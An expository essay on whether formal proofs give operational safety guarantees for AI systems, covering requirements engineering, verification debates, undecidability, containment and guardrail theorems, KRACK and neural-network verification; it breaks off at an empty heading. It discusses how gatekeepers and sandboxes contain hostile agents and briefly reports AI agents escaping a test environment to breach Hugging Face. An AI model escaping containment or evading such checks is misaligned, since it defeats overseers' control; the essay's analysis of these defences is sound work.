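# Whether Formal Mathematical Frameworks Provide Operational Safety Guarantees for AI Systems

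## What a formal guarantee states and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a design has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to processors, operating systems and railway signalling. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, the controllers of autonomous vehicles, and the software that stands between an AI agent and the tools it can use. Some proposals, such as the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI framework, would make proof a condition of deployment.

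A theorem has no exceptions, so it appeals to people who worry about rare and serious failures. But a theorem is about a mathematical object, such as a set of equations or a model of a program, and the people who run an AI system want to know about a machine in a particular building or a process on a particular server. Here, a *formal result* means a theorem, a machine-checked proof or a derived bound about a mathematically defined object. An *operational guarantee* means a claim about a running system, in its actual setting, that has enough support for someone to base a decision on it. People disagree about how far formal results can supply operational guarantees for AI systems.

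### A robot that stops

A warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second through aisles where people sometimes stand. A learned planner, which nobody can fully inspect, chooses its routes. A separate, much simpler program controls the brakes. When the distance sensor registers a person 1.5 metres ahead, this program sends a stop command that overrides the planner. The engineers want to prove that the robot never touches a standing person.

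They need a specification, a precise statement of the property they will prove. Let *d* be the distance in metres between the front of the robot and the nearest person in its path. The specification is that *d* always stays above zero. They also need a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the property must hold. In this model, the brakes start working 0.2 seconds after the sensor reading and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The sensor reports the true distance. The person stands still and is in view from at least 1.5 metres away. Each of these is an assumption, a condition that the proof relies on but does not establish.

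The robot covers 0.4 metres in 0.2 seconds at 2 m/s. A body that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels a further *v*²/2*a*, which here is 4/4, or 1.0 metre. The robot therefore needs 1.4 metres to stop and has 1.5 metres available.

### How a proof covers every case

That calculation covers only one case, a robot at full speed with a person exactly 1.5 metres ahead. The specification covers every speed up to 2 m/s, every distance and every moment of every run. Testing cannot check all of these cases because there are infinitely many. Engineers who drive the robot at a dummy a thousand times learn only what happened in those thousand runs. Even a finite set of cases is usually too large to test in full. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

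A proof avoids this problem with an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that is incompatible with the harm. If all three properties are proved, the harm cannot occur after any number of steps, and nobody has to list the cases.

Finding the invariant takes some thought, because the specification itself usually will not do. A robot moving at full speed 10 centimetres from a person satisfies *d* > 0 and violates it a moment later. What works is a stronger condition. Let *r* be the reaction time still to run, which is 0.2 seconds until the stop order goes out and then counts down to zero. The invariant is

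*d* ≥ *v*·*r* + *v*²/4 + 0.1

In words, the robot always has the distance it needs to stop, plus 10 centimetres. At the start the person is at least 1.5 metres away, and the right-hand side is at most 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.5, so the condition holds. It still holds while the robot drives, because the stop order goes out as soon as *d* falls to 1.5. During the reaction time, the distance shrinks by *v* metres per second, and the term *v*·*r* shrinks at the same rate. During braking, the distance still shrinks at rate *v*, and so does *v*²/4, because *v* falls by 2 every second. The robot then stays still until the way is clear. A collision would require *d* = 0, but *d* is never less than the right-hand side, which is always at least 0.1.

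Current work on AI agents follows the same pattern. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) covers agents that book hotels and make payments for other people. Before an operation can run, the agent must supply a proof that the operation keeps every agreed constraint, such as a ceiling of 2,000 euros on total commitments, in every state that a model of the tool allows. An initial step establishes the constraints, and each admitted operation preserves them. If the assumptions about the tools and the host are correct, the constraints therefore hold throughout, even if the agent is hostile. As with the robot's planner, nobody has to inspect the agent's internals.

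People make mistakes in long proofs, and an agent with its own interests might submit a bad one on purpose, so a program called a proof checker decides whether a proof written in a formal language is valid. The checker's small trusted core is called the kernel. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is routine, so anyone can supply the proof, including the agent under suspicion. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's agent tries to book an unrated partner hotel, although the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent would have to prove a false statement, for which no valid proof exists, so the booking is blocked without the system having to work out the agent's motive.

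Testing has one advantage over formal proof. A test uses the real system, including the actual floor and brakes, so the tester need not have thought of everything that matters. However, it covers only a few cases, while a proof covers every case of its model.

### World, machine and requirement

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, developed a scheme in the 1990s, partly with Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories, that sets out exactly what a proof of this kind establishes. Write W for the world assumptions, the facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. Write S for the machine specification, which describes what the machine does at its interface with the world, that is, how it responds to the signals it receives. Write R for the requirement, the condition in the world that the customer wants. The proof shows that

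W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S together. (Jackson reserves the word "specification" for S. In the wider usage a specification is whatever property someone sets out to prove, and for the robot that property is R.)

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which uses the letter E for W, adds the condition that R must follow from W and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". Any fact about the world that the argument relies on must therefore be stated in W, where others can check it.

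*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows how a guarantee depends on W, using the example of a zoo that wants a coin-operated turnstile whose entries never exceed its payments. The controlling software can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries. The guarantee therefore relies on two properties of the turnstile. The first is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. The second is that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these properties, software that locks the barrier in time to keep pushes from outnumbering coins also keeps entries from outnumbering payments. Jackson and Zave point out that observation could show either property to be false, for example if a visitor managed a push before the first unlocking signal. A child who climbed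 over the barrier would also violate the assumptions. The theorem would still hold, but the zoo would have admitted a visitor without payment.

The proof establishes the entailment, but not W or the claim that the machine satisfies S. Checking W requires examining the turnstile, and checking the claim about S requires examining the code, the computer and the wiring of the lock. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (Zave and Jackson, 1997), from which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes its definitions, explains the difference in terms of grammar. Requirements and specifications are in the optative mood and express wishes, while domain assumptions are in the indicative and describe the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. An engineer can make a wish come true by building something, but programming can't change whether a domain assumption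 is true. Zave has since summed up the paper's message about requirements as "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in operation. Jackson warns that machines change their surroundings in ways that are hard to predict, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notorious cases. This matters for any system that people work alongside. Warehouse staff who learn that the robots always stop, as the proof said they would, may begin to step out in front of them. An assumption about staff behavior that was true on the day of the proof can therefore be false six months later.

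### The wet floor

Suppose a pallet leaks overnight and the floor is wet in the morning. The brakes now slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. The robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes engage and another 4/2 = 2.0 metres before it stops, for a total of 2.4 metres. But the stop order goes out when the person is 1.5 metres away, so the robot hits them at about 1.3 m/s.

The braking program did what S requires, on time, and the proof contains no error. The theorem is still true, but it did not apply that morning because it assumes the robot brakes at 2 m/s², and the robot braked more slowly on the wet floor. The step showing that braking preserves the invariant does not hold there, because *v*²/4 shrinks only half as fast as the distance.

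Jackson separates failures of this sort from plain programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Hardware can perform correctly and software can satisfy its specification, and the result may still be disastrous. Something close to this happened to a Lufthansa flight that landed at Warsaw in 1993. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched the runway so lightly, and its left landing gear leg compressed so little, that the computer did not register a landing, and the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed about 9 seconds late. The case involves no theorem, but the software relied on compression of the landing gear to detect a landing, and for those seconds the aircraft was on the runway without enough compression to register.

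Often the engineers should have assumed less. If they assume only that the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s², and have the robot stop for anyone within 2.5 metres, the same argument covers both wet and dry floors. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) similarly relaxes an assumption about timing, by extending safety shields (programs that block a controller's unsafe actions) to cases in which observations arrive late. However, a robot that stops for anyone within 2.5 metres may hardly move in a busy aisle. The weaker assumption can also fail. If oil on the floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 2.9 metres to stop.

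The proof is still useful here. After the reaction time the original robot has 1.1 metres left, so it stops short of the person if its brakes slow it at more than 4/2.2, or about 1.82 m/s². The proof replaces the team's open question about whether the robot would ever hit anyone with a braking rate that a technician can measure each morning and a short list of other conditions. I think this is the best case for formal results, and it depends on someone taking the measurement.

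### From theorem to operational guarantee

"People may walk in aisle 4 while the robots are running" is an operational claim, and a manager who accepts it will take down a fence. The theorem is part of the support for that claim. The rest might be friction measurements, a brake maintenance log, a rule that the robots halt when the floor is wet, and many trial runs. How much support is enough depends on the decision and on what happens if the claim is wrong. Unlike a theorem, an operational guarantee is therefore a matter of degree, and many good ones involve no theorem.

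Ciliberto and colleagues are unusually explicit about how to get from a guarantee about records to one about the world. Their first theorem shows that the recorded state never breaks the contract. To extend this guarantee to the world, they add two conditions. *Fidelity* requires the record to remain a valid description of the world while operations run. *Adequacy* requires every world that a compliant record describes to be safe. They note that a payment recorded as within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. Given a precise definition of "safe", adequacy can itself be a theorem, and in their payment example it follows by arithmetic. Their proofs do not establish whether the definition captures what the parties wanted.

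The framework also requires a proof that the model of a tool allows at least one outcome. If the model allowed no outcome for some request, the claim that every allowed outcome is harmless would be vacuously true, because there would be no outcomes to check, and the proof would rule nothing out.

Formal proof is a form of verification, which systems engineers distinguish from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, summarizes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" It treats assurance as requiring both, together with sound specification, design and implementation.

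People can rely on a system because of a theorem only if several other conditions hold. The theorem must cover the situations that matter, but the robot's theorem assumes that people stand still, and people in warehouses walk. The world model must be accurate wherever the system runs, including on wet mornings. The program must meet the machine specification on the compiler and hardware actually in use. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs. Any numerical bound must be strict enough to be useful, since a proof that the chance of a collision is below one in two per shift would still allow collisions in almost half of shifts. Finally, people must apply the result only under the conditions it assumes. If a manager hears that the robot is proved safe and raises its speed to 3 m/s, the robot will need 2.85 metres to stop on a dry floor but will still start braking at 1.5 metres.

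## Arguments that no proof can guarantee a real system

Some critics hold that no proof can ever guarantee how a real system will behave, so they see little point in listing the conditions under which people can rely on one. Philosophers and computer scientists argued this in the 1970s and 1980s based on the nature of proofs and machines. A different argument relies on theorems about questions that no program can decide, which several recent papers apply to AI.

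### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. On their account, a proof is a message that its author tries out on colleagues at a blackboard and then circulates as a draft. Referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own work. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem if it survives this process, which exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

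De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs get no such treatment because they are long and shallow. Even a small program can need dozens of pages of proof that nobody would show to a friend. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Since nobody will read the proof, the programmer can only take it on faith. They also predicted that for a real program the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

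The prediction was wrong, and Paulson (2025) cites a counterexample in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Engineers have fully verified the functions of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Proof checkers also answer the main argument. Mathematicians have to read proofs to catch mistakes, but a checker catches mistakes in a formal proof that nobody reads. People still need a reason to trust the checker, but it is a single program that many people can read, use and attack over many years. People can therefore apply the social process to the checker and to the statement of each theorem, without reading the 20,000 lines. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later said that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. He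 objected most to its choice between sensible engineering without verification and a version of verification that only naive enthusiasts believed in.

Some of the observations still hold now that proof checkers exist. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. A proof that a program meets its specification is also worth less if the team rewrote the specification after watching the program fail, because the two are then no longer independent checks on each other. De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards and make its eventual failure worse. A manager who takes down a fence because the robots are proved safe runs the same risk. De Millo and colleagues found an example in the notes on Euclid,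 a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling errors in running programs, because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

### Models, machines and bridges

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), which the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith wrote for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, argues that proofs of correctness would not make it safe to let computers launch missiles on warning of an attack. A proof relates a program to a model of the world, and Smith held that nobody had a theory of how such models relate to the world itself. In 1960, the American early-warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack, an incident that Ladkin also discusses in *Limiting Program Verification*. If the designers' model of the sky omits the Moon, even a flawless proof would not prevent the false alarm.

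James Fetzer, another philosopher, argued in *Program verification* (1988) that because of this gap, verification as a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures and run on physical machines. Pure deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but people can learn how a machine behaves only through experience, which is always uncertain.

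Fetzer was attacking a view that people held. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had written in 1969 that people could in principle find out all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" by deduction from its text. When the logician Jon Barwise described the dispute to mathematicians in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, he quoted Hoare without the words about the environment. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to restore them. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle anything, because "environment" can mean a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection succeeds. If he meant the model, the deduction is possible but only as useful as the model is accurate. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, avoids the ambiguity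 by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. Strong claims still appear. The blogger egdaylight quotes the computer scientist Michael Hicks on a proof "that the code will always behave as it should" and objects that the proof concerns only a model of the running system.

Verification researchers replied that they had never made the promise Fetzer attributed to them. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of inventing the goal of an absolute guarantee. Bevier and two colleagues, whose letter Barwise reports, used the example of a logic gate, the smallest working part of a processor. They granted that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical function it implements. But they argued that if this made the function no guide to the gate, mathematics would be no guide to anything physical, and physics would be impossible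 too.

If Fetzer's argument defeats program verification, it also defeats structural engineering. An engineer's stress equations describe ideal beams, and a real girder may have a crack in it. De Millo and colleagues had already remarked that nobody can logically deduce that a bridge stands. People drive over bridges anyway because engineers combine those equations with inspections, load tests and long experience. Barwise concluded that the limits Fetzer identified are real and are shared by all applied mathematics. Fetzer insisted in an online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Much of the dispute was therefore about what "guarantee" means.

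Small errors affect bridges and programs differently. If the steel is slightly weaker than the engineer assumed, the bridge is usually only slightly weaker too, and a safety margin covers the difference. De Millo and colleagues stressed that changing one bit can wreck a program, and nobody knows how to make software 20 percent stronger than it needs to be. This sensitivity limits testing at least as much as proof. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which no test drive would reveal. Mathematics describes the inside of a processor unusually well, and Barwise rated models of computers above the average for applied mathematics. He thought models of users and surroundings were much worse, and wrote that modeling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modeling what a user believes, wants and is likely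 to do.

Fetzer's general argument is therefore weak against a proof about what a processor will compute, while Smith's is strong against a proof about what will happen in a warehouse or in the sky. Both are reasons to supplement proofs with testing rather than give them up. According to Paulson, the seL4 engineers test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is the one they intended.

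### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The mathematical argument applies to programs as abstract objects, which Fetzer agreed were suitable subjects for proof, so it does not depend on a gap between model and world.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result now usually stated as the claim that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. If such a program, D, existed, we could number all programs and write a new program, G, that takes a number *n* and uses D to check whether program *n* stops on input *n*. G then runs forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own number as input, G would do the opposite of what D predicted. D would therefore be wrong about G, so no such D can exist.

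Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to other properties of programs. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it. "Never outputs the launch code" is one such property.

The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose a program *q* that has the property. Given any machine *m* and input *w*, write a new program that first runs *m* on *w*, discards the result, and then runs *q* on the new program's own input. If *m* stops on *w*, the new program computes the same function as *q* and so has the property. If *m* never stops, the new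 program runs forever on every input and so lacks the property. Anyone who could decide the property for every program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Safety often concerns what a program does during a run and not the function it computes, so Rice's theorem does not always apply directly, but the same construction still works. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe if it succeeds. The safe stays shut forever if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Another program in the paper looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million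 steps and the safe stayed shut, but this does not prove that it always will.

A prohibition, such as a rule against opening a safe, is easier to check than a requirement that something eventually happen. If a program will open the safe, anyone who watches it long enough will see it do so, although no method can confirm compliance for every program that never will. Pérez-Acle proves that no general method can confirm either compliance with or violation of a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer at the next step, and answering one customer today does not show that tomorrow's customers will be answered.

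Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). To predict whether any given program would harm people, a containment program would have to solve the halting problem. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, is impossible in principle. Later papers go further. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier for a sufficiently expressive general AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls a safety-critical AI system, in the traditional engineering sense, "a logical impossibility".

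### What a checker may refuse

These theorems are about procedures that must give the right answer for every program, which engineers rarely need. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) call it a misreading to infer from them that nobody can prove any particular program safe. Mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The robot's braking program has a proof because engineers kept it simple and had an invariant in mind. They could choose which program to write, so they never had to analyze an arbitrary one.

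A gatekeeper who receives programs from others can refuse any program that comes without a proof. In terms of the three-way conflict in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, this gives up completeness and keeps the other two. In Pérez-Acle's more exact version, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it does not have to classify every program. Suppose a language has one instruction that opens the safe, and programs cannot alter their own code. The gatekeeper can then read each program's text and admit only those that do not contain the instruction. This rule excludes the Goldbach program, which may be safe, but excluding it does little harm.

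A gatekeeper that rejects every undecided program will always reject some that should be permitted. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable set of rules *n* bits long fails to approve some permitted program of about *n* bits. The theorem doesn't show that anyone would want to run that program, and in his simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the problems arose in adversarial cases, not typical ones. An AI trying to get harmful code past a gatekeeper is an adversary, but it gains nothing by submitting a program whose safety is undecidable if the gatekeeper rejects everything undecided.

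Containment also does not require predicting what a program will do. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that blocks forbidden actions when the program attempts them. Kang and Kim point out that the sandbox then needs its own guarantee that every way out passes through the part that does the blocking. This can be hard to establish, but people design the sandbox and can do so with a proof in mind.

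Exhaustive checking fails in practice even where theory permits it. Some defenders of universal checking point out that real computers are finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could examine them all, and Turing's theorem does not strictly apply. But there are far too many states to examine, as there already were inputs for a program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. A time limit does not help much, because Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what happens within the limit must take nearly the whole limit for some programs. An invariant again avoids the problem, because it needs no list of states. This also weakens *The Alignment Trap*, which argues that safety engineering depends on enumeration and that AI operates where enumeration is impossible.

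The undecidability theorems do not settle the hard question for AI, which is whether the systems people want, such as a large neural network that can discuss anything, have useful safety properties that anyone can state and prove.

### A theorem about guardrails

A claim of this kind by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached the news in 2026. Vassilev studied guardrails, the filters and rules that decide which requests an AI system will answer. In NIST's press release, he says his proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported this as established. Vassilev (2025) set out the proof in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May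 2026. The proof establishes a different result from the one he describes in the press release.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that a consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unproved if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list the axioms. Suppose a policy forbids infinitely many prompts. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are at most *n* bits long, so some forbidden prompt can be printed only by programs longer than *n* bits. Now suppose a program searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it finds a valid proof that a particular prompt has this property, then prints that prompt. The program must contain *n*, which takes only about 20 bits when *n* is a million. If the rest of the program takes 100,000 bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, so a successful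 search would make it print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker accepts no proof of these true statements.

Those unprovable statements concern how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without settling that question. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, and Vassilev's theorem holds for it, but a few lines of code can enforce it without error. The theorem therefore cannot imply that every guardrail lets some forbidden prompt through. The search program in the proof itself relies on a procedure that recognizes forbidden prompts, because it goes through them one by one. The paper's version for finite prompts has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement about compression is false, and the proof uses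 the checker's failure to confirm it as support for the theorem, even though a checker should not confirm false statements.

Vassilev may still be right about the guardrails that companies use. Companies want to ban help with building a bomb rather than a particular word, and an attacker can ask for that help in endlessly many ways. One of his examples, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for attack instructions. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is good evidence about the systems in the competition. It also supports his practical advice, which does not depend on Gödel, to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and plan for quick recovery.

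### Where a proof leaves the risk

Kang and Kim explain that the undecidability results do imply a limit on testing, which can prove a system unsafe but cannot prove it safe. Logicians call a claim that at least one thing passes a mechanical check Σ₁, and a claim that everything does Π₁. Safety is Π₁ because it requires that no violation occur for any input and any number of steps. The existence of an exploit, an input that makes the system do what it must never do, is Σ₁, so a single example proves that the system is unsafe. An attacker needs to find only one, while a defender whose tests have all passed knows only that the tested inputs did no harm.

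Better testing does not remove the difference between a clean test record and a proof. Kang and Kim prove that any program that proposes attacks, however well trained, combined with any computable rule for when to stop, will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would produce a procedure that decides an undecidable question. They conclude that a system with a clean test record and no proof is at best a "lucky guesser". That is too strict for most decisions, since tests that resemble ordinary use provide some evidence of how often a system will fail. It is fair when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker will look for ones the tests missed.

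Only a proof can establish a safety claim for all inputs, but Kang and Kim identify four places to which it moves the remaining risk. One is the verifier, which may accept an invalid proof, as bugs in the kernel of the Lean proof checker have allowed. Another is the theory, meaning the axioms and rules the proof uses. If a safety claim were provable but false, some run of the system would violate it. The theory could prove that this run occurs by calculating it, and so would contradict itself. A proved safety claim is therefore true as long as the theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it. But every proof in the theory relies on this same assumption, and logicians have studied such assumptions for a century, while an unproved claim that a new program is safe is supported only by that program's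 tests.

The third risk is in the definitions, because the formal statement of "no escape" may not capture what people mean by escape. This is the informal step that De Millo and colleagues said no proof could cover. Pure mathematics has these three risks too, but the fourth, a mismatch between the model and the deployed system, arises only for things that run in the world. This is Smith's gap, and people have to examine it again for each deployment, often while an adversary is examining it too. Kang and Kim give the example of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. The deployed test environment could do something that its validators had not modeled, so even a valid proof about the validators' model would not have prevented the escape.

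## The specification: is the proved property the harm in question?

Before anyone can prove that a system will not cause some harm, someone has to express the harm as a formula. This takes several steps, and each can leave out part of what people feared.

### From a feared harm to a formula

A driverless car has to obey stop signs, and the feared harm is a collision at a junction. The engineers who build the vision system cannot state that harm in terms of a camera image, so they pick a cause they can influence, the car missing a stop sign. This leaves out collisions with any other cause. They then narrow the problem to the classifier, a neural network that takes an image and outputs the kind of sign it shows, and require it to output "stop" for every image of a stop sign. This leaves out the brakes and the software that controls them. The requirement is still not a formula, because nobody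 can define in terms of pixel values which images show a stop sign, which is why the car needs a neural network. So the engineers collect photographs that people have labeled, and require the classifier to keep the right label on every image that differs from one of these photographs by at most a small amount in each pixel. That is a formula, and a program can try to prove it, but it leaves out signs in fog, signs behind a branch, and almost every sign that nobody photographed.

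Researchers work with specifications of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. One of its problem sets uses three traffic-sign classifiers. For each classifier, the designers picked three test images at random and wrote five specifications per image, one for each size of change to the image, for a total of 45. One of the classifiers labels 96.45 percent of German test images correctly but only 81.50 percent of Chinese ones. It could satisfy all fifteen of its specifications and still mislabel almost one in five Chinese signs.

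Other specifications fail in ways that are easier to miss. "Whenever the classifier reports a stop sign, the car stops" is vacuously true of a car whose classifier never reports one. "The car slows down at every stop sign" is too weak, because a car that slows from 50 to 49 km/h satisfies it. "The classifier's label does not change when the image changes slightly" is the wrong property to prove if the concern is wrong labels, because a classifier that labels every sign a speed limit satisfies it.

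A proof checker cannot catch errors in the specification, because people make them before the formula reaches it. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Only someone who knows what the mathematician intended can notice the error, and in Levine's example someone notices it after the tool is in use.

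### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks from the mid-2000s, shows how long such a gap can last. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the radio it connects to. Both sides compute a session key from the network password and two fresh random numbers, then use it to encrypt what they send. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He et al., 2005) proved that this four-way handshake keeps the session key secret from outsiders and assures each side of the other's identity.

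Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could read traffic on WPA2 networks anyway. Their attack, known as KRACK, makes a phone reuse counter values. The phone encrypts each packet with the session key and a counter value, and it must never use the same value twice with the same key. It installs the key and starts the counter after the third message of the handshake, then confirms with the fourth. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message, and the access point, receiving no confirmation, sends the third again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so its next packets repeat values it has already used.

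Repetition is dangerous because the key and counter together determine a stream of bits, *k*, which the phone combines with the message. If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ use the same stream, the attacker receives *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Combining the two cancels *k* and leaves *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. An attacker who can guess *m*₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, can then work out *m*₂. Some Linux and Android devices were less secure still, because their software had already erased the session key from memory and so installed a key of all zeros the second time.

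None of this refuted the 2005 proof, and both properties it proved remain true. The attacker never learns the session key that the two sides agreed on, even when a phone ends up using zeros instead, and cannot pose as either side during the handshake. But the formal model did not include installing the key, so nobody had stated, let alone proved, that a phone installs each key only once. Cryptographers had separately proved that the encryption method was secure provided no counter value repeats. Neither proof showed that phones would meet that condition. The handshake theorem showed that a stranger could not learn the key, which did not rule out the harm Wi-Fi users feared, that a stranger would read their messages.

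The remedy was a software patch and a better specification. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, modeled the handshake together with key installation and the counters. Their model captures the KRACK attacks, and they proved that the patched protocol prevents them.

### Local robustness and how to prove it

The stop-sign formula is an example of local robustness, the property that researchers most often try to prove about image classifiers. Let *f* be the classifier, *x*₀ a particular image, and ε a small number. The classifier is locally robust at *x*₀ if

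*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* with |*xᵢ* − *x*₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

where *xᵢ* is the brightness of one color in one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 2/255, every value may move up or down by two of the 255 steps that an ordinary image file distinguishes. People care about the property because an attacker can often change a network's answer with alterations too small to see. There are far too many altered images to test one by one, about 10²¹⁴⁷ at this ε even for a tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

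*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for settling such questions exactly in networks built from ReLU nodes, which add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Apart from that choice between two cases, everything in the network is linear, and the simplex algorithm solves systems of linear constraints efficiently. To prove a property, the program searches for an input in the given range that violates it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range.

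A small network can show how such a proof works. It has one input *x* and two nodes, which compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and it outputs their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1, a verifier checks two cases for an output above 1. If *x* is zero or positive, the nodes give *x* and 0, so the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, they give 0 and −*x*, so the output is −*x*. Both outputs are at most 1, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

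A network with *n* ReLU nodes can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks. Reluplex avoids most of the cases in practice. It gives each node one variable for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU equation. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only when it has to.

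Katz and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommends either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Each has 300 ReLU nodes that can be active or inactive, so checking every combination would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if it is close and on a collision course.

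These are among the best specifications in the field because the inputs are physical quantities, and an expert can say what the right advice is across a whole range of encounters without starting from labeled examples. They are still partial, since a network that recommended turning toward the approaching aircraft would satisfy the rule against reporting "clear of conflict". The rule also covers only one recommendation, not the flight that follows from a series of them. VNN-COMP likewise checks networks on their own, and Sasaki et al. describe a companion competition that checks the behavior of whole systems controlled by a network.

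### What verifiers can check in 2026

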